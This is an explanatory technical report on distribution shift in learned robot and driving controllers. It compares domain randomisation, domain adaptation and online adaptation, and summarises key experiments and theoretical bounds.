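# Domain randomisation, domain adaptation and online adaptation: three responses to distribution shift in learned robot and driving controllers

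## Distribution shift in controllers, and three ways to respond

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a machine-learning system's training data and those it encounters in use. In robots and self-driving cars, the system is often a controller, or policy, which is a function that maps observations, such as camera images or joint angles, to actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. A learned controller is a neural network that engineers train on recordings of a competent driver or operator, or by trial and error in a simulator. It is reliable, at best, on inputs that resemble its training data, but it keeps encountering other inputs in use. Researchers have three broad responses: domain randomisation, domain adaptation and online adaptation.

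### Training distribution and support

The training distribution is the probability distribution of situations from which the training data come. Strictly, its support, or coverage, is the set of situations with positive probability, but sensor noise gives almost any camera image some tiny probability, so this definition excludes almost no images. In practice, the support is the set of situations that training samples often enough for the network to learn from, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from outside that set.

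Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. They add that a network may do badly on rare inputs even when training and deployment follow exactly the same distribution, because a finite data set holds too few examples of such inputs.

Whether a situation counts as new also depends on how one describes it. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for programs that predict the paths of road users, uses one function to describe each recorded traffic scene and a second to sort the scenes, by description, into a "seen" and an "unseen" set. Models train only on the seen set and are tested on the unseen one. A different describing function may put the same scene in the other set.

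Not every OOD input is dangerous. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, give the example of a ground robot that has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is far outside its training data but doesn't affect whether the robot will hit a wall. They contrast this with a vision system that has learned to drive in cities, whose predictions on a country road may be both wrong and overconfident.

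### Why control is harder than classification

A controller's output helps determine its next input, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next. Suppose a driving controller has learned by imitation from recordings of a driver who keeps close to the middle of the lane. It steers slightly wrong, and the car ends up half a metre to the left. The camera now shows a view of the lane that rarely occurs in the recordings, so the next steering error is likely to be larger, and the view after that even less like the recordings. The car can leave the training distribution in this way even if the road and conditions are the same as in the recordings.

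*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) formalises the problem. Statistical learning usually assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states when policy $\pi$ is in control, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Ordinary imitation minimises the error under $d_{\pi^*}$, the states the expert visits, but performance on the road depends on the error under $d_\pi$. The two distributions diverge at the first mistake, so in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the drive.

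This is why researchers distinguish two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the controller's planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. A closed-loop test lets the controller drive, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. A good open-loop score does not guarantee a good closed-loop score. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a comparison on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a rule-based planner. In that comparison, gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested drift more directly by adding random noise to the acceleration and steering commands of two planners, so that small errors in execution could build up along the route. The planner trained in closed loop, on states its own driving had produced, lost much less of its score than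 the other.

Recordings of good driving also contain few situations where something is about to go wrong. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes two driving policies that approach a simulated junction while a fire truck, already in view, crosses it. Both keep accelerating. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the training data consist mainly of successful crossings and contain no corrections for this kind of hazard.

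### Fog, worn tyres and a roundabout

A hypothetical controller has learned to drive in one town, in clear weather, on good tyres, among right-angled junctions. Three things then happen to it.

In the first case, fog changes how the scene looks, which is an appearance shift. The images lose contrast and distant detail. The road, the car and the correct steering stay the same, although a prudent driver would slow down.

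Some months later, the images are normal again, but the tyres have worn down. The same brake pressure now stops the car later than it did in training, and the same steering angle turns it less in the wet. This is a dynamics shift, in which the same action has different effects. It may not be visible in a single camera image.

When the car then reaches its first roundabout, it faces a structural shift. Visibility is good and the tyres are new, but the car has to give way, go round and leave at the right exit, a manoeuvre that its training data never contained. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) reports simulated driving tests in which two controllers with almost perfect scores in a standard test completed at most a fifth of their roundabout runs.

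The usual machine learning terms do not make these distinctions. Sinha and colleagues separate covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right output for each input stays the same, from concept shift, where the relation between input and output changes. They illustrate covariate shift with a drone's vision model that has learned from daytime images and flies at night, and concept shift with a model of the drone's motion that becomes inaccurate as the actuators slowly degrade. Fog is close to covariate shift and worn tyres to concept shift. But the roundabout is also a covariate shift, since the correct action in a roundabout has not changed. The term therefore groups fog with the roundabout, although the controller already has the manoeuvre it needs in fog and lacks it in the roundabout. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, comes closer by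 separating visual from structural differences. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which deals with predicting traffic movements, separates environmental shifts from shifts in motion behaviour, and counts an unfamiliar city as an environmental shift, along with rain and snow.

There is evidence that the distinction matters in practice. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains a novelty, such as an animal where a pedestrian would normally cross, an obstacle of an unknown shape, or a road with every lane blocked. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the novel routes than on the familiar ones. To compare kinds of novelty, they scored the four strongest models by the harmonic mean of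 success rate and driving score, a measure of driving quality. The largest drop by far, 53.6%, was on routes that required behaviour rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting before a complete blockage.

One of the four, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so it has no images to misread. It still lost 69.5% on the blocked roads, more than any of the models that drive from sensors, so better vision alone would not have solved the problem. A rule-based program with the same kind of privileged information completed over 95% of the routes, which shows that they were possible to drive. It is not a fair comparison with the four models, though, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

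The same benchmark also shows that the categories can overlap. In one scenario a wall blocks the road, and in four cases out of five the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All four models went from nearly full marks to zero, including one with a laser scanner that measures distance directly. The wall looks unlike anything in training, and it also requires an unfamiliar stop. The benchmark does not test anything like the worn tyres, and the benchmark paper does not claim that its results carry over directly to real streets.

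### Reality gap and performance gap

Many controllers train in a simulator, and for them the first shift comes on the day they leave it. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, describe a simulator by two models. The transition model $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the next state of the world after action $a$ in state $s$. The observation model $O(\cdot \mid s)$ gives what the sensors deliver in state $s$. The reality gap is the difference between simulator and world, and consists mainly of two averages:

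$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and the averages run over what happens in the real world. If the simulator models only clear days and new tyres, fog contributes to $G_{\text{perc}}$ and worn tyres to $G_{\text{dyn}}$. The roundabout need not contribute to either, because a structural shift changes which states arise and may leave both models unchanged. Even if a simulator reproduced the optics and physics of a roundabout perfectly, the controller would still fail there if it had never been trained on one.

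The performance gap concerns one policy. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, with later rewards discounted, then

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\rvert .$$

This gap can be small while the reality gap is large, because only differences that alter a policy's actions or their results can affect its reward. A simulator may get every wall colour wrong without reducing the reward of a policy whose actions don't depend on wall colour. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the world is neither attainable nor necessary. They cite work in which physical parameters chosen for good control outperformed the most probable estimates of those parameters.

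Conversely, a policy that has learned to exploit one small flaw in the simulator can perform very well in simulation and fail in reality. The performance gap is meaningful only alongside the level of performance, because a policy that crashes as often in simulation as in reality has a gap of zero.

### Three operations on the support

The division into three responses comes from Filos and colleagues, who present it in a diagram and a short discussion of related work. The diagram shows a cloud of training points and some new points outside it. Let $S$ be the support of the training distribution and $x^*$ a new input outside $S$.

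Domain randomisation enlarges $S$ before the controller is used. Engineers repeatedly draw a simulator's parameters from a wide distribution, hoping that the real world will fall within its range. Filos and colleagues give the example of *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), which trained a collision-avoidance policy for a small quadrotor in synthetic corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture. The policy then flew the quadrotor through real buildings using a single camera, although its training had included no real images. It had some collisions, but fewer than the methods it was compared with. The renderer was not especially realistic, so the policy performed tolerably across a wide reality gap. To prepare a car for fog in the same way, engineers would render the training town in a wide range of haze and lighting.

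In the diagram, domain adaptation leaves $S$ unchanged and moves the input. It looks for a function $g$ such that $g(x^*)$ lies in $S$ and requires the same action as $x^*$. A foggy bend would become a clear bend of the same shape. As an example of this approach, McAllister and colleagues trained a generative model on familiar images only. Given an unfamiliar image, the model produces several familiar ones that might correspond to it, and the robot predicts collisions from those.

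Online adaptation enlarges $S$ during use, with feedback from outside. An expert, meaning a human driver or a stronger program, supplies the correct action in situations that the controller has reached, and these join the training data. The method of Ross and colleagues, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the current policy act, has the expert label each state it reaches with the correct action, adds these labels to the data collected so far, and trains again. In fog, the human driver would take the wheel, and the recording would join the training data. Ross and colleagues worked with video games and repeated rounds of training, not with a machine in service, but in both settings the policy's behaviour determines which cases the expert labels.

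For any of these methods to work, the input must be in $S$ and the controller must act correctly on it. Randomisation needs a simulator that can produce the novelty. Replacement needs a familiar counterpart, and McAllister and colleagues concede that some inputs have none. For example, a car that interprets a foreign stop sign as permission to go will probably crash. Expert feedback must arrive before any damage occurs.

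Filos and colleagues favour online learning over the other two responses. They consider exhaustive randomisation impractical for a task as large as driving, and point out that projection is not guaranteed to work under arbitrary shifts. They argue that online learning can eventually cover the whole distribution, provided that the expert is available often enough. Their own method is a form of online learning, so the ranking deserves some caution. McAllister and colleagues, two of whom later co-wrote the Filos paper, had argued that a robot that adapts online would have to experience potentially catastrophic events to learn from them.

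The classification also leaves out system identification, in which engineers estimate the real machine's physical parameters from measurements and correct the simulator to match. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish methods that reduce the reality gap from methods that overcome it, and system identification is a leading example of the first kind. It shifts the training distribution without necessarily widening it, and engineers often use it alongside randomisation.

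### How usage varies

Papers use the three names differently, and the meaning of "domain adaptation" varies most. Sinha and colleagues apply it to any algorithm that uses some inputs from the new domain, usually without labels, to improve a model for that domain. This includes simply giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. Paudel likewise uses the term for training with data from the target domain, and classes the work of both McAllister and Filos as run-time monitoring instead. Aljalbout and colleagues first describe meta-learning, in which a policy learns to adjust to varying simulators, as a form of domain adaptation, but a page later they use the term only for methods that adapt the observations.

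Domain adaptation here means making inputs or internal features from the new domain match those of the training domain. Much of this happens during training, using data already collected from the new domain. The form in the Filos diagram, called run-time projection, replaces each unfamiliar input with a familiar one while the controller is running.

"Online adaptation" is similarly ambiguous. In rapid motor adaptation, a technique for walking robots, a network infers a compact description of the current dynamics from recent motion, such as the load or the slipperiness of the ground, and the policy adjusts its actions accordingly. Some researchers call this online adaptation because the robot's behaviour changes during operation. But the networks' parameters don't change after training, no expert intervenes, and the robot can recognise only the kinds of variation it encountered in simulation.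 This report therefore treats the technique as a refinement of domain randomisation, and reserves "online adaptation" for controllers whose parameters change in response to external feedback gathered in use.

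## Domain randomisation: how it is done and what it has achieved

### The objective and the training loop

Reinforcement learning in a simulator normally looks for the policy that earns the most reward in one simulated world. Domain randomisation looks for the policy that earns the most on average over many. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, collect the simulator's adjustable quantities in a list of numbers $\mu$, such as the mass of each part of the robot, the friction of an object and the delay between commands. Engineers choose a probability distribution $\rho_\mu$ over these numbers, and training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

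$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big].$$

The inner average is the policy's expected total reward in one world, with $\mu$ fixed. It runs over trajectories $\tau$, the possible sequences of states and actions over $T$ steps. The outer average runs over worlds.

If some value of $\mu$ made the simulator behave exactly like the real machine, and $\rho_\mu$ often produced values close to it, the real world would be one more draw from the training distribution. No simulator is that accurate, so the practical argument is weaker. Peng and colleagues note that policies trained on a single setting tend to exploit quirks of the simulator and learn movements that are impossible on a real robot. Training over many settings discourages policies from exploiting quirks that appear only in some of them, because doing so brings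 little reward on average, but it does not discourage them from exploiting quirks common to all settings.

Peng and colleagues used this objective to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Their training loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a target position for the puck, and draw $\mu$ from $\rho_\mu$. Most of the physical settings stay fixed for the whole episode.
2. Let the current policy act in the simulator with these settings for 100 actions, or about four seconds.
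3. Store the states, actions, rewards and $\mu$.
4. Pick stored episodes at random. Use them to train a second network, the value network, to predict future reward from a state and an action, and shift the policy towards actions for which the prediction is higher.
5. Return to the first step and draw again.

The reward is −1 at every step until the puck reaches the target, so most early episodes contain no success to learn from. With probability 0.8, the algorithm therefore replaces a stored episode's target with a position the puck did reach and recalculates the rewards.

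The value network receives $\mu$ as an input, but the policy does not, because the exact friction and masses are unknown on the real robot. The value network is used only during training, so it can rely on values known only in the simulator.

Domain randomisation also works without reinforcement learning. To train a vision network, engineers generate a random scene, render it, and compare the network's output with the correct output, which the simulator already contains.

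### Appearance and dynamics

Random textures, lighting and camera positions prepare a policy for appearance shifts, and random masses, friction and delays prepare it for dynamics shifts. If the colour of the table changes between episodes, the correct action stays the same, so the network can learn to ignore colour. But a change in friction also changes how hard the robot should push an object, and a single observation does not reveal the friction. A network that reacts only to the current observation can therefore at best learn a compromise, while one with memory can measure how far the object slid and adjust the next push.

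Experiments on real robots support this. Peng and colleagues' robot arm got the puck to its target in 89% of trials when its policy had a memory and in 67% when it did not. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm. Their policy with a memory achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 for a policy without one. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could correctly predict from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average 80% of the time.

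The ranges differ a good deal between experiments. For appearance, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave every surface a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. They changed the number, position and shininess of the lights and put up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. They moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm around its approximate real position, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in each direction and changed its field of view by up to 5%. For dynamics, the experiments with the arm and the hand used these ranges, among others:

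| Quantity | Arm pushing a puck (2017) | Hand turning a block (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.25 to 4 times the default for each part of the arm | 0.5 to 1.5 times for the object and the parts of the hand |
| Friction | coefficient of 0.1 to 5 for the puck | 0.7 to 1.3 times for all surfaces |
| Damping of the joints | 0.2 to 20 times | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1.5 times |

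Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters. To imitate delays in the real controller, they added a random extra time, averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds, to the 40 milliseconds between actions. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm and relied on wide parameter ranges instead. Andrychowicz and colleagues used narrower ranges for the hand and centred many of them on values they had found by calibration.

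### From corridors to a robot arm

In the earliest of the landmark experiments, Sadeghi and Levine trained a quadrotor controller only in synthetic corridors. It flew 164 metres with six collisions in one university building, and 55 metres with four in another that had narrower corridors and glossy walls. A comparison controller collided 13 times in the first building and 7 in the second over similar distances. The flights do not isolate the effect of randomisation, because the comparison controller had also learned in simulation, to recognise free space one metre ahead, and differed in lacking the first controller's reinforcement learning.

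In a separate test, Sadeghi and Levine trained four networks to mark the free space in an image and compared them on 620 real images with depth measurements. The network trained on random textures and lighting did better than two trained on fixed ones and one trained on a realistic reconstruction of corridors in one of the test buildings. For this task, varied training images helped more than realistic ones. However, the simulator contained no reflective doors, and the drone crashed into one.

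Tobin and colleagues tested whether the approach was accurate enough for gripping, which requires more precision than avoiding walls. Each of their networks estimates the position of one object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single webcam image. The training images had deliberately unrealistic textures. On 480 real images the error averaged about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot then used two of the networks to find objects in increasingly cluttered scenes, and ordinary motion-planning software to move. It picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

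Tobin and colleagues also tested parts of the training setup by removing them one at a time. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the number of different texturings dropped below 1,000. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training scenes barely affected the error when the target was alone on the real table, raising it from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. When other objects were on the table, it raised the error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, so random colours and lights alone had evidently not prepared the network for clutter. Training with clutter helped even when the real objects were unfamiliar. Using a network trained with geometric shapes around a food can, the robot successfully grasped the can from among real groceries nine times in ten.

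Peng and colleagues varied the physics in their arm's simulation, which none of the work above did. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, so the policy did not rely on vision. A policy with a memory, trained on randomised dynamics, succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation, which also had no memory, failed in all ten of its trials. It is fairer to compare that policy with the memoryless one trained on randomised dynamics, which succeeded in 67% of 12 trials.

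They then held single quantities constant during training to see which ones mattered. Success on the real arm fell to 25% without sensor noise, to 29% with a constant time between actions, to 48% with constant friction and to 64% with constant masses in the arm. Noise and timing thus mattered more than friction and mass. The policy also succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the bottom of the puck, a change that nobody had simulated. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or 8 hours on 100 processor cores.

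### The robot hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe their simulation of the hand as a rough approximation. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the joints of the real hand, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. So besides randomising the physics, they added effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delayed commands, tracking markers that disappear for a moment, and small random forces on the block. They also withheld the readings of the hand's touch sensors from the policy, which is a simple way to remove those sensors' part of the reality gap. The readings depend on air pressure and temperature, among other things, and would have been hard to simulate.

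The study tested randomisation directly on the real hand. It ran five policies for ten trials each, alternating between them in case the hand changed during testing. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal without success, or completed 50 rotations. The median was 13 rotations with full randomisation and 0 with none. When one element was left out at a time, the median was 8.5 without sensor noise, 2 without varied physics, and 2 without the added effects.

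The ten trials with full randomisation ranged from 1 rotation to 50, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 may be chance. The difference between 13 and 0 is much less likely to be chance, since the best trial without randomisation reached only 6. Even with full randomisation, the policy performed much worse than in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum.

Randomisation also made training much slower. Without it, a policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task, which took 1.5 hours on the team's computing cluster. With everything randomised, reaching the same performance took about 100 years of simulated experience and 50 hours of computing. The standard set-up used 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs.

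The hand did worse with other objects. Its median was 5 rotations with an eight-sided prism, and it never managed more than a few in a row with a sphere. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the sphere may have been harder because they had not randomised any parameters for rolling.

### Automatic domain randomisation

Choosing the ranges for the hand took months of manual adjustment, with repeated tests on the robot. OpenAI's follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), uses an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation to choose the ranges instead.

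The simulator has $d$ parameters, and training draws parameter $i$ uniformly between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. Both limits start at the calibrated value, so there is initially only one simulated world. The algorithm then switches at random between collecting training experience, with all parameters drawn from their current ranges, and testing the policy at the edge of a range.

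For an edge test, it picks one parameter, such as the size of the cube, and one of its limits, such as the upper one. It sets the size to exactly that limit, draws the other parameters as usual, runs the policy and records how many goals the policy achieves. After $m$ such tests of the same limit, it takes the average result $\bar p$ and compares it with two thresholds, $t_L$ and $t_H$:

$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_H,\\ \phi_i^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_L,\\ \phi_i^H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

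If the policy does well at one edge of the range, the algorithm moves that limit outward by a fixed step $\Delta$. If the policy does badly there, the algorithm moves the limit inward by the same step. It then discards the recorded results and starts again. Testing at the edge is important because a policy could do well on average over a range and still fail at its extremes.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by an entropy,

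$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big),$$

which rises by about 0.69 when every range doubles. They returned to the block task and tested one training run at three points on the real hand. The entropy rose from −0.881 to −0.135 and then to 0.126, so that by the last test the typical range was about 2.7 times as wide as at the first. The average number of rotations rose from 1.4 to 3.2 and then to 13.3. The later versions had also trained for longer, so width alone may not explain the rise.

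A comparison with manually chosen ranges avoids this problem. A policy trained with the manual ranges from 2018, for the same 14 days and on the same simulator, averaged only 2.7 rotations on the real hand. In simulation it averaged 42.5, slightly more than the 40.5 of the policy trained with automatic ranges. A much longer and larger run with automatic ranges reached 32 rotations on the real hand.

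The original 2018 policy also did worse when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again. Its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, presumably because they had modified the hand in the meantime and the manually chosen ranges suited the earlier version.

Growing the ranges gradually also sped up training. Akkaya and colleagues trained other policies from scratch on fixed ranges. These all learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges started narrow and grew, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning more.

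### The Rubik's cube

The same team applied the method to a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy carried them out by turning the top face or rolling the cube to bring another face to the top. The test sequence had 43 such steps. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence six times and all of it twice. The cube in these trials contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles too, the policy reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

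The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. This scale makes it hard to tell how much automatic ranges contributed to the success. When two policies were each trained for two weeks with a quarter of the usual computing power, the one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 steps and the one with manual ranges averaged 1.8. Neither reached the halfway point in any trial. Akkaya and colleagues had also made the simulated hand match the real one more closely, which they report improved performance significantly.

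By the end of training, the ranges were much wider than any the team had set by hand. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², and the cube's edge from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, or about 15% either way, compared with 5% for the block in 2018. The policy again used its memory to adapt to this variety. In 10,000 simulated trials, the average time to roll the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds during a trial, to about 4 seconds. When the experimenters erased the memory halfway through, the time jumped and then fell again. When they disabled a joint, the policy failed more often at first and then partly recovered. On the real hand, it still managed several moves with a rubber glove on or with some fingers tied together, although nobody counted the successes.

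The vision network for the cube provides some of the strongest evidence that randomising appearance works. Without randomisation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on rendered images and by 129 degrees on real ones, too much to be useful. Randomisation raised the error on rendered images to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

More recent work also uses randomisation to help a policy transfer between robots. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tests a policy on a type of hand it has not trained on, and reports that randomisation raised the score from 80.1 to 85.7. This effect is much smaller than in the 2018 experiment, though the task and measure are different.

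### Can a simulator cover driving?

Filos and colleagues judged in 2020 that exhaustive sampling was impractical for driving. A short list of numbers, such as size, mass and friction, can describe a block fairly well, but not a street full of people who react to one another.

Self-play avoids part of this problem. A copy of the policy being trained controls every road user in the simulation, so engineers do not have to specify how the traffic behaves. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that the traffic also becomes more competent as the policy improves, which produces harder situations without manual design. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight GPUs. Training lasted ten days, according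 to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which at that rate amounts to about 10,000 years of driving. This is close to the amount of experience used to train the Rubik's cube policy, and it required a small fraction of the hardware.

The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it outperformed earlier methods on recorded scenarios with human drivers and led on three driving benchmarks. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. All of these tests were simulated, although some of the scenarios come from real roads.

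The quantity of simulated traffic is no longer the obstacle it seemed to be in 2020, but Gigaflow's training left much unvaried. *TerraZero* describes Gigaflow as a combination of self-play and domain randomisation, on synthetic maps only. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* explains that training varied the weights of the terms in the reward, so that copies of one policy drove in different ways. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all followed the same model of motion, as *SHRED* (2026) notes. Visual appearance played no part in the training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) observes that earlier self-play results in driving came from policies that receive the scene as a list of geometric data instead of camera images. Fog cannot affect such a policy in the simulator, but on a real road it can affect the vision system that supplies the list.

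Independent attempts have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with open-source software and several changes to the training. The models did not match the original's performance, and driving in the Estonian city of Tartu remains a longer-term goal. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that planners trained by self-play for 100 billion steps did not generalise well from traffic made up of learned policies to traffic that followed a standard rule-based model, and that longer training did not close the gap. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with solving this problem. Tobin and colleagues had similarly found that a large number of images could not make up for too little variety in textures.

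Human drivers may be a harder case than rule-based ones. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference between self-play policies and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may drive unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Self-play training does not cover human driving if no copy of the policy has ever driven that way.

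Several 2026 projects try to fill these gaps. *SHRED* gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals. *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* render the scene from each driver's viewpoint, so that policies can learn from images. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* trains a policy by self-play on a map of the city where the car will drive. This needs no recordings of local drivers, but it prepares the policy for only that city.

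In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates both camera images and laser-scanner output (Waymo, 2026). It is adapted from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that builds virtual environments from text prompts. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* mentions tornadoes and encounters with elephants among the scenes. A Waymo spokeswoman told the trade publication TTNews that older simulators depend on data collected on the road, while the new one can simulate situations that the company's cars have never observed. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses these worlds to train its driving system on rare cases.

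This answers one objection to randomisation for driving, that nobody can model every strange event by hand. Realistic images cannot show whether a car trained on generated tornadoes will do the right thing in a real one. Choosing rare scenes by prompt also differs from sampling a wide distribution, since someone still has to think of each scene. Speed is another constraint. Waymo describes its model as running in real time, so a single simulated drive produces one hour of driving per hour, while Gigaflow, which draws no images, produces roughly 370,000 hours of driving in the same time.

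## What wide sampling guarantees, what it costs and how it fails

The case for domain randomisation is an argument with three premises:

1. Some setting of the simulator behaves like the real world.
2. Training samples that setting, or settings close to it, often enough.
3. A single policy can do well in every setting that training samples.

If all three premises hold, the policy should do well in the real world, because its training has in effect included real-world conditions. The experiments with the robot arm and the robot hand are evidence that the premises can hold closely enough to be useful, but they don't explain when to expect this. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) assumes the first premise and works out mathematically how much reward a policy may still lose.

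### Randomisation as a latent Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a control task. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone.

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of such processes, or worlds. The worlds share their states, actions and rewards but have different rules for the next state, for example because friction differs. Each episode takes place in one world, which is drawn uniformly at random and stays fixed for all $H$ steps. The policy receives the current state but not the identity of the world. This model is called a latent Markov decision process because the world is hidden from the policy.

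When the world is known, the best action depends only on the current state and the time remaining. In a latent process the world is hidden, so earlier states and actions also matter as evidence of which world the controller is in. The best policy therefore generally needs memory, which is consistent with the results for the arm and the hand.

Chen and colleagues assume that training succeeds completely and returns $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, the policy with the highest average reward over all the worlds. They also assume that the real world, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is one of these worlds. Their measure of failure is

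$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in the real world and $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is what the best possible policy for that world would earn. This differs from the performance gap: a policy that does equally badly in simulation and in reality may lose a great deal by this measure.

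### Upper and lower bounds

The largest possible loss is $H$, or one unit of reward per step. Suppose there are $M$ worlds, and that in each of them a suitable policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Theorem 2 of the paper then gives

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\Big),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most this, up to a constant factor". The loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If the task lasts 100 times as long, the bound on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Roughly speaking, the policy gives up some reward early on to find out which world it is in, and it has the rest of the episode to benefit.

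In the proof, Chen and colleagues first construct a policy that does tolerably well in every world. It keeps a list of the worlds that are still possible, acts as if the most rewarding of them were the real one, and removes worlds whose predictions turn out wrong. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in any world. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average reward, its average loss is also at most $C$. In the worst case, however, all of its losses fall on a single world, which may be the real one, and the loss there can reach $M$ times $C$.

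Theorem 3 gives a lower bound. For any policy, with or without randomised training, there is a set of $M$ worlds in which it loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, provided that the task is long enough and $M$ is neither too small nor too large. So no method can guarantee, in general, a loss that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{H}$. Apart from the logarithm, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in $H$, but the upper bound grows as $M^{3/2}$ and the lower as $M^{1/2}$.

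The loss can be much smaller if the worlds are easy to tell apart. Theorem 1 covers sets of worlds in which any two differ by at least a fixed amount in the outcome of some action in some state. The bound then grows only as $\log^3 H$, because a limited number of tests can identify the real world.

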